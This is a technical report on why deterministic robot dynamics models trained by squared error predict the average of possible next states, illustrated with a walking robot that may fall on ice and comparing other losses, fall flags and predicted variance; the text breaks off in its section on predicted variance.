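# Regression to the mean in deterministic dynamics models trained by squared error

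## What is a learned dynamics model, and what is it trained to do?

A dynamics model is a function that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. In a learned dynamics model, the function is a neural network trained on recordings of the system in motion, rather than a set of equations written by an engineer. Robots use these models to predict the results of actions before taking them. Model-based reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards with the help of a model, uses them to reduce the number of real trials, which are slow and sometimes break the robot.

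A deterministic model returns a single next state for each input, while some other learned dynamics models attach probabilities to their predictions. Training usually minimizes squared error, which is the squared distance between the predicted next state and the actual one, averaged over the training data. This works well when a given state and action lead to only one outcome. If they can lead to several, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of those outcomes (the conditional mean), which may be a state the system never visits. In this report, "regression to the mean" refers to this pull of a prediction towards the average of the possible outcomes.

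### A robot on an icy patch

The running example is a walking robot crossing a patch of ice. Its state is a list of numbers giving the height of its torso, the angles of its joints, and the speeds of its parts at one moment. Its action is the set of commands sent to its motors. A transition is the step from one state to the next when the robot takes an action.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses only torso height, which is 1.25 m when the robot is standing and 0.30 m when it has fallen. The robot has a 0.02 probability of falling on each step on the ice. A failure check is a rule for labeling a state as a crash or a fall, and here it counts any height below 0.70 m as a fall.

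These numbers are illustrative, but two of them match *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot in Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning tasks. According to its documentation, the torso starts at about 1.25 m, and by default the run ends once the height is no longer above 0.7 m, "usually meaning that it has fallen". The ice, the fallen height of 0.30 m and the 2% chance are not in Hopper. Hopper also ends the run if the torso tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which the example leaves out. A toppling robot would probably reach that limit first, since a rigid body leaning 11 degrees loses only about 2% of its height.

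The example also differs from Hopper in the length of a step. Hopper advances 0.008 seconds per step by default, and a torso in free fall takes about 0.44 seconds, or 55 steps, to drop from 1.25 m to 0.30 m. A "step" in the example should therefore be read as an interval of half a second or more, long enough for a whole fall. In a model with shorter steps, the states of the standing and falling robots would diverge gradually.

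Now suppose the robot can either cross the ice or walk around it. A planner compares candidate actions by the cost or reward of their predicted outcomes. To look more than one step ahead, it uses a rollout, in which the model predicts the next state, then takes that prediction and the next action as input, and repeats this until it has predicted a whole trajectory. The real robot doesn't move during a rollout. The planner's only information about falls comes from the predicted heights and the result of applying the failure check to them.

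### The standard recipe

Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) described the method in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, and it has changed little since. They used four simulated robots, including a hopper whose state is 17 numbers and whose action is three.

They began by recording transitions. Each robot started near a fixed pose and executed random actions while the computer logged what happened. For the hopper this initial set was 20 runs of 200 steps. They then cut the logs into single transitions and trained a network to take the state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ and output the change in state, $s_{t+1}-s_t$. They preferred the change to the next state itself because consecutive states are nearly identical when the time step is short, which makes the effect of the action hard to learn. (For the averaging problem the choice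 makes no difference. The present state is known, so adding it to the average change gives the average next state.) Training minimised

$$\mathcal{E}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{1}{2}\left\|(s_{t+1}-s_t)-\hat f_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded transitions, $\hat f_\theta$ is the network and $\theta$ stands for its weights. Before training, they rescaled every component of the data to mean zero and standard deviation one, so that positions and velocities would count equally.

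This formula treats falls like any other outcome. A prediction that misses the torso height by 10 cm adds the same amount to the error whether the true height was 1.25 m or 0.65 m, even though in the second case a prediction 10 cm too high is above the 0.70 m failure threshold. The planner applies the failure check only later, when it scores the predictions.

To choose each action, Nagabandi and colleagues sampled $K$ random action sequences of $H$ steps, used the model to predict the trajectory for each with $\hat s_{t+1}=\hat s_t+\hat f_\theta(\hat s_t,a_t)$, and picked the sequence whose predicted trajectory had the highest total reward. The robot executed only the first action of that sequence, measured its real state, and planned again. This method is called model predictive control, and its frequent replanning corrects many of the model's errors. For the hopper, they used $K=1000$ and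 $H=40$ with time steps of 0.02 seconds, so each plan covered 0.8 seconds. As the robot collected data under the planner's control, they added it to the training set and retrained the model.

The hopper managed a double or triple hop after about 10,000 steps of experience and then stopped improving. Nagabandi and colleagues attributed this to the reward, which is a simpler explanation than averaged predictions. The reward consisted of forward speed, a constant and a small penalty for effort, with no penalty for falling. They thought forward speed was too weak a signal for a controller that planned only a short way ahead to keep the robot upright.

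LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a current deterministic model that follows the same plan. It starts from camera images instead of joint angles, so it first needs an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a vector of learned features. The model makes its predictions in the space of these vectors, called the latent space. A second network takes the current vector and an action and predicts a single next vector. The training loss is the squared distance between that prediction and the encoder's vector for the actual next image, plus a term that stops the encoder from mapping every image to the same point. Planning again means sampling action sequences and rolling them out, here with the cross-entropy method, which keeps the best samples and draws new ones near them. The score is the squared distance between the last predicted vector and the vector for a picture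 of the goal. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (October 2026) adopts LeWorldModel's training method for its own robot planner.

*Learning Neural Observer-Predictor Models for Limb-level Sampling-based Locomotion Planning* (Kulkarni, Poulakakis and Huang, 2025) describes the closest example to the robot on ice, a network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. The network learned from 40 minutes of simulated walking and 10 minutes of data from a real Vision 60 robot. Its main training loss is the mean squared error over an entire predicted trajectory of 200 steps, or four seconds, whereas Nagabandi and colleagues trained on one step at a time. Given a sequence of velocity commands, the network predicts one future path for the body and all the joints. It can do this for 1,000 command sequences in 13 milliseconds on a modest graphics chip. This speed partly explains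 why a single prediction per sequence remains attractive.

Many well-known systems are not purely deterministic. PlaNet and the Dreamer family, for example, add a random component to the predicted state so that it can represent more than one future, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *World Models*, a survey of the field. The survey also warns that purely deterministic models often give "averaged or overconfident predictions".

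### Why one recorded state can have several successors

Averaging affects the model's predictions only when some states and actions in the data have more than one possible successor. Real recordings usually contain such cases, for at least four reasons.

One is randomness, such as a gust of wind that hits the robot in mid-stride and that no earlier measurement could have predicted. The standard mathematics of the field allows for this. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, another survey (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020), defines the transition function as one that takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over next states.

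Often, though, the outcome does depend on something definite that the record leaves out. The robot that Kulkarni and colleagues used has a walking controller from its manufacturer, whose internal states affect the next movement but are not included in the robot's measurements. In Hopper, the default observation omits the robot's position along the track. If ice covered part of that track, two records could agree in every number while one robot stood on ice and the other on dry floor.

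Other agents add unrecorded variables. A person walking towards the robot may stop to let it pass or keep going, and these choices lead to very different next states. The record includes her position and speed but not her intention.

The remaining source is dynamics so sensitive that differences too small to measure determine the outcome. Such dynamics are common in legged robots because their feet hit the ground. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) describes the transitions at contact as very stiff, with rapid changes of state in the training data that violate the common assumption of bell-shaped model errors. On the ice, whether a foot grips or slides might depend on whether it lands two millimetres to the left or to the right. The physics could be deterministic, and the sensors would still log the same numbers in both cases.

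These causes are indistinguishable from the training loss alone. In each case, the recorded answers differ for inputs that are identical, or so close that a smooth function gives them nearly the same output. The causes differ in what an engineer can do about them. Moerland and colleagues point out that earlier observations can partly make up for hidden variables but cannot remove true randomness. Kulkarni and colleagues, for example, estimate the hidden internal states from a short window of past measurements and commands.

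Collecting more of the same data does not help. It reduces the uncertainty that comes from having seen too little, which Moerland and colleagues distinguish strictly from randomness in the transitions. With a million more crossings, we could estimate the 0.02 very precisely, but the next crossing would still end in one of two ways. When a hidden variable is responsible, the 0.02 also depends partly on how the data was collected. If the recorded robot mostly kept to the dry floor, falls will be rarer in the data than they are on the ice.

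A branch is one of several clearly separate outcomes that can follow the same recorded state and action, and a distribution of outcomes with two or more branches is multimodal. If the standing robot's torso ends its stride anywhere between 1.24 m and 1.26 m, those outcomes form one branch with a little noise, and their average is still a good standing height. The fall adds a second branch at 0.30 m, with almost no outcomes in between. To illustrate the general problem, Moerland and colleagues plot 500 samples from an invented transition function, take a slice at one state and action where the outcomes are multimodal, and mark the single value that squared-error training would produce there.

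### Two meanings of "regression to the mean"

Most people who know the phrase "regression to the mean" know it from statistics, where it means something else. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable to men's, then averaged each pair of parents into a "mid-parent". On average, the children deviated from the general average of 68¼ inches by about two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did, so mid-parents three inches above it had children about two inches above it.

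Regression to the mean does not require heredity. In *Time to Stop Focusing on Catch-Up Growth*, Leroy and Frongillo (2026) give an example in which two people measure the same 200 healthy children within minutes of each other. The 20 children who measured shortest the first time will tend to have a slightly higher average the second time, because some of them were in that group only due to a first measurement that was too low. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, the effect appears whenever two paired measures are not perfectly correlated.

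Galton's effect therefore concerns extreme measurements and the less extreme ones that tend to accompany them. A dynamics model averages outcomes even when no measurement is extreme. The robot can be halfway through a normal stride, and the model will still predict a height between standing and fallen. The model's mean is also taken only over the outcomes that can follow one particular state and action, whereas Galton's is taken over the whole population.

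The shared name has some basis. Galton's two-thirds rule gives the average height of children for a given height of mid-parent, and a network trained by squared error likewise gives an average outcome for a given input. Statisticians still call fitting such a rule regression. The average is a sensible summary of heights because many children are about that tall. Galton noticed a possible exception in families whose parents differed most in height, where he saw "a faint tendency to fall into two sets": some sons and daughters were nearer to the taller parent's height and others nearer to the shorter parent's. He judged that the mid-parent was still all that one needed to know, and he lost little by this because the sets overlapped so heavily, whereas the robot's two sets are 95 cm apart.

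## Why does squared error make a network predict the average next state?

For a single state and action, with the robot in mid-stride on the ice, the network predicts the next torso height with one number, $c$. The actual height $Y$ is 1.25 m in 98% of crossings and 0.30 m in the other 2%, so the conditional mean is $m=0.98\times1.25+0.02\times0.30=1.231$ m. We want to find the $c$ that gives the smallest average squared error.

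### The derivation

Start by measuring both the outcome and the prediction from the mean:

$$Y-c=(Y-m)+(m-c).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(Y-c)^2=(Y-m)^2+2(m-c)(Y-m)+(m-c)^2.$$

Now average over many crossings. In the middle term, $m-c$ is a fixed number and $Y-m$ averages to zero, because $m$ is the mean of $Y$. The middle term therefore disappears, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-c)^2\right]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(c-m)^2.$$

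The first part is the variance of the outcome, which doesn't depend on the prediction $c$. The second part is zero when $c=m$ and positive everywhere else, so the mean is the single best prediction. For a full state, the squared distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences of their components, so the same argument applies to each component separately. The best prediction is therefore the vector of the components' means.

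*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) does this calculation for a neural network, averaging over all inputs as well as all outcomes. The result has the same two parts, and the network's weights appear only in the part that measures distance from the conditional mean. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training reduces that part to zero.

This is why a larger network doesn't fix the problem. A small network might predict 1.20 m on the ice because it fits the data poorly there. More capacity or data would bring the prediction to 1.231 m, but not to 1.25 m or 0.30 m, where the expected squared error is higher.

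In the example, training cannot reduce the average squared error below 0.0177 m², and this value is a poor indication that a fall is possible. Heights scattered around 1.231 m in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13.3 cm would leave the same error. Bishop points out that least squares cannot distinguish a bell curve from any other distribution with the same mean and variance.

Rescaling the data before training does not change the result, and neither does predicting changes in state, because multiplying every value by a constant, or adding a constant to every value, does the same to the average. A nonlinear transformation does change the result. If the network predicted the logarithm of the height, its best answer would be the average logarithm, which converts back to the geometric mean of 1.215 m, still neither standing nor fallen.

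Bishop warned that "the average of several correct target values is not necessarily itself a correct value". *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) repeats this warning almost word for word about networks that learn features without labels.

### What other losses would predict

Replacing squared error with absolute error, $|Y-c|$, changes the best prediction from the mean to the median. Lowering a prediction of 1.25 m by 1 mm increases the error by 1 mm in the 98% of crossings where the robot stays up and reduces it by 1 mm in the 2% where it falls, so the average error rises. The same would be true if the robot fell 49% of the time, but above 50% the best prediction jumps to 0.30 m. With two branches, absolute error therefore avoids the impossible in-between height, but its best prediction does not reflect the less likely branch.

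In *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026) consider two equally likely futures and conclude that squared error and absolute error both lead to a prediction between the two that matches neither. They are right that a single prediction cannot represent both futures, but their conclusion is too strong for absolute error. When the futures are exactly equally likely, every point from one to the other, including the futures themselves, has the same expected absolute error. If one is even slightly likelier, the best prediction is that future.

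Absolute error can still produce impossible states when there are more than two branches and several components. Suppose exactly one of three joints is about to buckle, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each joint stays straight in two cases out of three, so its median is "straight", and the predicted state has no buckled joint. Squared error would predict all three joints one-third buckled.

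Engineers often use Huber loss to limit the influence of outliers. It is quadratic for errors up to a chosen threshold and linear beyond it. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) describes the best prediction under Huber loss as an intermediary between the median and the mean. In the ice example, with a threshold of 0.10 m, the linear part limits the influence of the fall, and the best prediction is about 2 mm below standing height. Raising the threshold increases this shift until it reaches the mean's 19 mm.

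If the loss is zero for an exactly correct answer and one for any other, the best prediction is the single most likely outcome. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) compared this rule with squared error on images of handwritten digits. Each test image contained 100 small pictures chosen at random from 54,000 digits and 5,400 blanks. They added noise and then computed the best reconstruction under each loss. Squared error gave blurred digits. The most-likely-outcome rule gave more and more blanks as the noise increased, although only one picture in eleven was blank. This happened because the blanks were all identical and the digits were all different, so a blank was far more likely than any particular picture of a digit. Similarly, this rule could predict a fall even when most outcomes were standing, if falls always ended in the same position and standing positions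 varied.

Quantile loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates at different rates, and *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (2023) lists it as the loss for predicting a chosen quantile. It is one way to make a rare fall visible. The 1% quantile is the height with 1% of the probability at or below it. The robot falls 2% of the time, so the 1% quantile is 0.30 m, but the 5% quantile is 1.25 m and doesn't show the fall. The engineer therefore has to know in advance which component matters, which direction is dangerous and roughly how rare the danger is.

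| Loss | Best single prediction | If the robot falls 2% of the time | If it falls 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 1.231 m | 0.870 m |
| Huber loss, threshold 0.10 m | Between median and mean | 1.248 m | 1.183 m |
| Absolute error | Median | 1.250 m | 1.250 m |
| Zero-one loss | Likeliest outcome | 1.250 m | 1.250 m |
| Quantile loss, set to 1% | 1% quantile | 0.300 m | 0.300 m |

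Some models treat the outcome $Y$ as a Gaussian (a bell curve) centered on the prediction $c$, and train the network to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. With a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the negative logarithm of the probability density is $(Y-c)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, so minimizing it gives ordinary least squares, as Bishop shows.

The other is cosine loss, which some models use in latent space when they scale every feature vector to length one. It depends on the angle between the predicted and actual vectors. Song, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *Branch-JEPA* that the best prediction points in the direction of the mean vector, unless the mean is zero. If the vectors for standing and fallen were at right angles, a 2% chance of falling would turn the prediction about 1.2 degrees from standing towards fallen. If two equally likely vectors pointed in opposite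 directions, their mean would be zero and every prediction would have the same expected loss.

Song and colleagues note that changing the loss changes which summary of the possible outcomes a model predicts, but a model with a single output still cannot predict two separate outcomes. They add that a mixture of several expert networks has the same limitation if it blends the experts' answers into one prediction.

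A network trained by squared error can still predict several futures if it has a random input. Porcher and colleagues train their model, FlowWM, this way. During training, its network receives the past and a blend of random noise and the features of the actual future, and learns the direction from the noise to those features. It still learns an average, but of directions. To make a prediction, the model starts from fresh noise and follows these directions step by step, so different starting points can end in different futures. The derivation above applies to a model that takes only the state and action as inputs and uses its output directly as the next state.

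### Every loss that leads to the mean

Squared error is the most familiar member of a larger family. A Bregman divergence starts with a strictly convex function $F$, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. The loss for predicting $c$ when the outcome is $y$ is the height of the graph at $y$ above the tangent line drawn at $c$:

$$D_F(y,c)=F(y)-F(c)-F'(c)(y-c).$$

With $F(y)=y^2$, this is $(y-c)^2$. To find the best prediction for any other $F$, average the loss over outcomes and subtract its average when the prediction is the mean. The terms in $F(Y)$ cancel, and what remains is itself a Bregman divergence:

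$$\mathbb{E}[D_F(Y,c)]=\mathbb{E}[D_F(Y,m)]+D_F(m,c).$$

This generalizes the earlier split. The first part doesn't depend on the prediction, and the second is zero only when $c=m$. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) gives the proof for vectors. It also shows that swapping the arguments, so that the prediction comes first and the outcome second, generally makes the best prediction another kind of average.

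Banerjee, Guo and Wang proved the converse in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005). Under mild conditions, if the mean is the best constant prediction for every possible distribution of outcomes, the loss must be a Bregman divergence. An engineer who wants to avoid predicting the mean needs a loss outside this family. Making the penalty asymmetric is not enough. With the Bregman divergence generated by $F(y)=e^{5y}$ and heights in metres, predicting "standing" for a robot that falls gives about four times the loss of predicting "fallen" for one that stays up, but the best prediction is still the mean, 1.231 m.

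The clean split into two parts is also unique to this family. Heskes (2025) explains in *Bias-variance decompositions* that absolute error and zero-one loss have no equally clean split.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is also minimized by the conditional mean. *On loss functions which minimize to conditional expected values and posterior probabilities* (1993) identifies it and squared error as two of the simplest losses with this property. In classification, the engineer wants the mean. If the label is 1 for a fall and 0 for staying up, the average label is 0.02, which is the probability of falling. The average is useful here, even though the same averaging gives a meaningless result when the target is a height.

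### How weak the training signal is

The mean is the best prediction, but on the ice it is only slightly better than a prediction that leaves out the fall entirely. If $p$ is the probability of falling and $d$ the gap between the two heights, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{always standing: } p\,d^2=0.0181,\qquad \text{mean: } p(1-p)\,d^2=0.0177.$$

The difference is $p^2d^2$, or 0.00036 m². The improvement is exactly a fraction $p$ of the error from always predicting "standing", so here it is 2%. For a fall that happens once in a thousand steps, it would be 0.1%.

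One missed fall adds as much squared error as about 9,000 predictions that are each 1 cm off. But a single predicted height can remove only a fiftieth of the error that falls cause, because moving it towards the fallen height adds error in the 98% of cases where the robot stays up.

The mean is 1.9 cm below standing height, so representing the fall reduces the loss on the ice by as much as correcting a constant 1.9 cm error there. If ice accounts for only 1% of the training data, this reduces the average loss over the whole dataset by as much as correcting a 1.9 mm error everywhere. Torso height is only one component of the state, and the network is reducing errors in joint angles and speeds at the same time.

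### Why a truthful sample scores twice as badly

If a model gets the distribution exactly right and predicts by sampling from it, it outputs 1.25 m in 98% of cases and 0.30 m in 2%. Every prediction is a state that can occur, and falls appear at their true rate.

The first formula gives a draw of $c$ an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(c-m)^2$. The draw has the same distribution as the outcome, so the average of $(c-m)^2$ over draws is also $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The total is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, or 0.0354 m² on the ice. For any distribution, a random sample from it has exactly twice the expected squared error of the mean. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026) uses the same identity in a proof about an unrelated problem, recovering hidden matchings.

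Blau and Michaeli proved the corresponding theorem for image restoration. An algorithm can produce images with the same overall distribution as real ones with at most twice the minimum squared error, for example by drawing from the correct distribution for each degraded image. In their comparison of 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs, the most natural-looking results had nearly $\sqrt{2}$ times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or nearly twice the squared error. The error can be less than twice the minimum if a method matches the overall distribution of images without having the right distribution for each input. But a dynamics model that gives the right probabilities for each state and action and then samples once has, on average, twice the minimum squared error.

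This matters when engineers choose between models by their squared error on held-out data. The truthful sampler has a higher squared error than both the averaging model and a model that always predicts standing. It also does worse than any constant prediction within 13.3 cm of the mean, including 1.35 m, which is 10 cm above the standing robot. Averaging several samples improves the score, but only by bringing the prediction closer to the mean. On the ice, the truthful sampler would have to average 49 samples per prediction to match the model that always predicts standing.

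### What happens with limited data

So far, the network has had unlimited data. With limited data, it learns an average that depends on how many falls the recorded crossings happen to contain. If the probability of a fall is 2%, 50 crossings contain no falls 36% of the time (average height 1.250 m), one fall 37% of the time (1.231 m), two falls 19% of the time (1.212 m) and three or more 8% of the time (at most 1.193 m). It takes 149 crossings to have a 95% chance of recording at least one fall. Estimating the 2% probability with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 4,900 crossings, more than the 4,000 transitions in Nagabandi and colleagues' initial dataset for the hopper.

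If the data contain no falls, nothing in the loss distinguishes this ice from safe ground. The network will predict about 1.25 m unless it was trained on falls in similar states. More data removes this error but not the error caused by averaging.

When only one or a few crossings end in a fall, the result depends on how the network generalizes between neighboring states. Real states are lists of continuous measurements and almost never repeat exactly, so "50 crossings from the same state" means 50 crossings from similar states.

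A very flexible network can memorize the recorded crossings, predicting 0.30 m at the exact state where the robot fell and 1.25 m at the others, with zero training error. But if chance decided the outcome, knowing where one fall occurred doesn't help predict the next crossing. In the extreme case, the network would give every new state the outcome of its nearest recorded neighbor. That outcome is in effect a random draw from the distribution, so the expected error on new crossings is again twice the variance. The planner would also get the same prediction every time it queried the same state, and for most states on the ice that prediction would be "standing".

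A less flexible network fits one smooth function to the whole neighborhood, so the fall lowers the predicted height a little for many states. If half of these states are on dry floor, the network may learn a 1% chance of falling for all of them and predict about 1.24 m throughout, which is too high for the ice and too low for the dry floor.

Bishop describes this choice as a balance between bias and variance. Bias is the error of a network too simple to follow the true pattern, and variance, in this second sense of the word, is how much predictions depend on the particular data collected. A finite dataset limits how flexible the network can be without overfitting, and a larger dataset raises that limit. A network that smooths the fall over dry floor makes an error of bias, while one that memorizes the fall makes an error of variance.

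A network can also fail to learn falls that are in its data. Training usually adjusts the weights once per batch, a small random group of transitions. Suppose each batch contains 256 transitions, 1% of the data comes from the ice and 2% of those transitions are falls. Only about one batch in twenty then contains a fall. That batch pulls the prediction down sharply, and the standing outcomes in the following batches push it back up. If training stops early, or if a penalty on complexity outweighs the small gain from fitting the fall, the prediction may stay near 1.25 m. Whether a given network omits the fall, memorizes it or smooths it depends on the network's architecture, the length of training and how closely the recorded states are spaced, as well as on the size of that gain.

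Even a perfectly trained network learns the frequency of falls in its training data, and selecting transitions by their outcome changes that frequency, whether or not falls are truly random. If an engineer includes every fall ten times to give the network more examples, the apparent probability of a fall on the ice rises from 2% to 17%, and the best prediction drops to 1.09 m. The opposite mistake is easy to make with tasks like Hopper, where a fall ends the run and is therefore always the last transition. A script that trims the final transition from each run would delete every fall, and the best prediction would be 1.25 m.

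## What does the average look like when one outcome is a rare fall?

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot falls on its next step. The fallen height is 0.95 m below the standing height, so a network that has learned the mean predicts a torso height, in metres, of

$$\hat h = 1.25-0.95\,p.$$

With $p=0.02$, this is again 1.231 m, and no crossing ends at that height. The prediction is an averaged state, the mean of several branches used as if it were a state that could occur. It still looks plausible, because a robot that bends its knees a little also loses 2 cm of height. From the height alone, the planner can't distinguish that crouch from a one-in-fifty chance of a fall.

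The failure check compares 1.231 m with 0.70 m and returns "no fall". It returns the same answer for every $p$ up to

$$p^*=\frac{1.25-0.70}{1.25-0.30}\approx 0.58.$$

The planner treats a fall as certain once its probability reaches about 0.58, even though the robot may still stay up as often as 42% of the time. The predicted height is 0.709 m at a probability of 0.57, which counts as safe, and 0.699 m at 0.58, which counts as a fall.

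The value 0.58 depends only on where the threshold lies between the two heights, not on how much damage a fall would do. If the robot dropped to its knees at 0.65 m, which still counts as a fall, the check would not return "fall" until $p$ exceeded 0.92. If it slid off a ledge and ended up 0.95 m lower than in the original example, the check would return "fall" once $p$ exceeded 0.29. The check therefore detects deeper falls at lower probabilities, but a 2% chance of falling would reach the threshold only if the fallen robot ended up 27.5 m below its standing height.

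Raising the threshold doesn't help much. To detect a 2% chance of a fall, the engineer would have to set it above 1.231 m, less than 2 cm below the height of a standing robot. Any stride that dipped by 2 cm would then count as a fall, and so would any prediction 2 cm too low.

### A rare fall and an even split

When standing and falling are equally likely, the predicted height is 0.775 m, 47.5 cm from either outcome. An engineer who plotted the predictions would probably notice that the robot never ends a step at that height. The failure check would not flag the prediction, because 0.775 m is above the 0.70 m threshold.

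If the fall has probability $p$, the predicted height is $0.95p$ metres from the standing height and $0.95(1-p)$ metres from the fallen height. The distance to the nearer of the two is largest when both outcomes are equally likely, and it shrinks in proportion to $p$ as the fall becomes rarer. Joint angles and speeds shift in the same way, so when $p = 0.02$ they move 2% of the way from their average values in the standing branch to their average values in the fallen branch. An average that includes a rare fall therefore looks like an ordinary state with a small error, whereas an average of two equally likely outcomes is often easy to recognize as impossible.

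Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, describes a robot that is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, depending on something the model can't observe. The average of the two routes goes straight through the obstacle, so a planner that checked this average for collisions would reject an action that never causes one. Huang also mentions the opposite error, in which a rare failure branch disappears from the mean prediction.

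### How the choice of coordinates changes the average

Suppose the state also includes the robot's tilt, and the robot always falls forwards and ends up lying at 90 degrees to the vertical. The averaged tilt is then $90p$ degrees, or 1.8 degrees on the ice. Hopper's limit of 0.2 radians is about 11.5 degrees, so a check on tilt would return "fall" once $p$ exceeded 0.13, a much lower probability than the check on height requires. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) lists the corresponding limit for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, as 1.0 radian, which the averaged tilt would reach only if the same fall were 64% likely.

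Now suppose the robot is certain to fall, but equally likely to fall forwards (+90 degrees) or backwards (−90 degrees). The average tilt is 0 degrees, which is upright. A check on tilt alone would never return "fall", however likely a fall was. A check on height would still detect this fall, since the height is 0.30 m in both branches.

Engineers often replace an angle with its cosine and sine. In these coordinates, the two fallen positions are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their average is (0, 0). No angle has these coordinates, because the cosine and sine of any angle form a vector of length one. A trained network would output a vector near (0, 0), and its direction would depend on small errors in training. A program could detect the problem by measuring the vector's length, but converting the prediction back to an angle would discard the length and keep only the direction.

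The average vector's length is less useful when falls are rare. With a 1% chance of falling each way and a 98% chance of standing upright, the average is (0.98, 0), which points upright but is 2% too short. The average is the same for a robot that never falls but wobbles with a bell-shaped spread of 11.5 degrees around upright. The shorter length shows that the tilt is uncertain, but not whether the robot might fall.

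Angles can also create branches that don't exist physically. A joint at 179 degrees is in almost the same position as one at −179 degrees, but the average of the two numbers is 0 degrees, the opposite direction. If the angle is represented by its cosine and sine, the average points to 180 degrees, which lies between the two positions. Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-Based Micro-Data Reinforcement Learning*, argue from experiments on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, that multimodal predictions matter around "discrete jumps in the system state", even if the real dynamics are deterministic. A wrapped angle adds such a jump even when the joint moves smoothly.

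These examples follow from the fact that the average of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the averages. A weighted sum of the model's outputs, plus a constant if needed, therefore equals the correct average of that sum. For example, if the state includes the heights of the head and the torso, the predicted difference between them is the correct average difference. This generally isn't true of other functions of the state, such as the failure check, a step function of height that equals 1 below 0.70 m and 0 otherwise. Averaging the check over the outcomes gives 0.02, the probability of a fall, but applying it to the average outcome gives 0.

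### A separate output for the fall

An engineer can get the right order by applying the check to the recorded states before training. Each transition is then labeled 1 if the robot fell and 0 if it did not, and an extra network output predicts this label from the current state and action. As in classification, the best prediction is the average label, 0.02, which is the fall probability the planner needs.

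The same works for more than two outcomes if each state is one-hot coded, as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the outcome that occurred. If the robot stands in 95% of cases, kneels in 3% and lies flat in 2%, the average of the recorded lists is (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), which is the full distribution. For a robot in a small grid of cells, a deterministic network with one output per cell could represent every possible future this way.

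This doesn't scale to a full robot state. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, and dividing each into ten intervals would give $10^{11}$ combinations, each with its own output. Coding the numbers separately needs only 110 outputs, but it loses information about which values occur together. The network could predict the right probability of buckling for each joint and still not represent that exactly one joint will buckle. A fall flag avoids this problem for one event, if the engineer chooses the event before training.

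Training the flag with cross-entropy can also give the network a stronger training signal for rare falls. Suppose the true probability of a fall is 0.02 and the network outputs 0.001. Its expected squared error is less than 2% above the minimum, which is the same weak signal as for the height. Its expected cross-entropy is 42% above the minimum, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes an output close to zero when a fall does occur.

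*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) adds a flag of this kind to TD-MPC2, a planner that uses a learned latent model, and applies it to simulated humanoids. Their runs commonly end when any part other than a foot touches the floor. An extra output, trained with cross-entropy alongside the rest of the model, predicts the probability that the run ends at each step. During planning, the method lowers the weight of later rewards as these probabilities accumulate, rather than cutting off the trajectory at one step. A 2% chance of falling would multiply the weight of everything after that step by 0.98. The stated reason is that the predicted signals are noisy, and a hard cut-off would make the estimated value of a plan vary too much.

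Rounding the flag to 0 or 1 would undo most of the benefit, because the planner would treat any chance of a fall below 50% as no fall and any chance above 50% as a certain fall. This is hardly better than checking the averaged height, which put the switch at 58%.

MathWorks' *rlIsDoneFunction*, a documentation page for its MATLAB reinforcement learning software, shows how easily this information can get lost. In the page's example, a network predicts whether a run has ended. The function "evaluate" gives a 0.4595 probability that it has, while "predict" returns 0 for the same input. The network is untrained, so the numbers mean nothing in themselves. The software offers both a deterministic and a stochastic setting, and the example leaves it unclear whether the 0 came from rounding or from a random draw. The difference would matter to a planner, because random draws would produce falls at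 the predicted rate over many rollouts, but rounding a 2% chance would never produce one.

The flag's prediction also depends on its inputs. The same MathWorks software lets the engineer predict the end of a run from the current state and action, from the next state alone, or from other combinations. Suppose the network uses only the next state and is trained on real next states. A robot at 1.25 m is standing and a robot at 0.30 m has fallen, so the network learns the failure check. In a rollout, its input is the averaged height of 1.231 m, and it will probably return a value close to 0. It would return exactly 0.02 if it interpolated linearly between the two heights, but nothing in the training data makes it do so. A flag predicted from the current state and action avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the averaged height.

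### Does a predicted variance help?

Many dynamics models predict a spread as well as a mean. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained networks that output the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian for each state and action. For a single height, the expected loss is, up to constants,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(\mu-m)^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\sigma^2.$$

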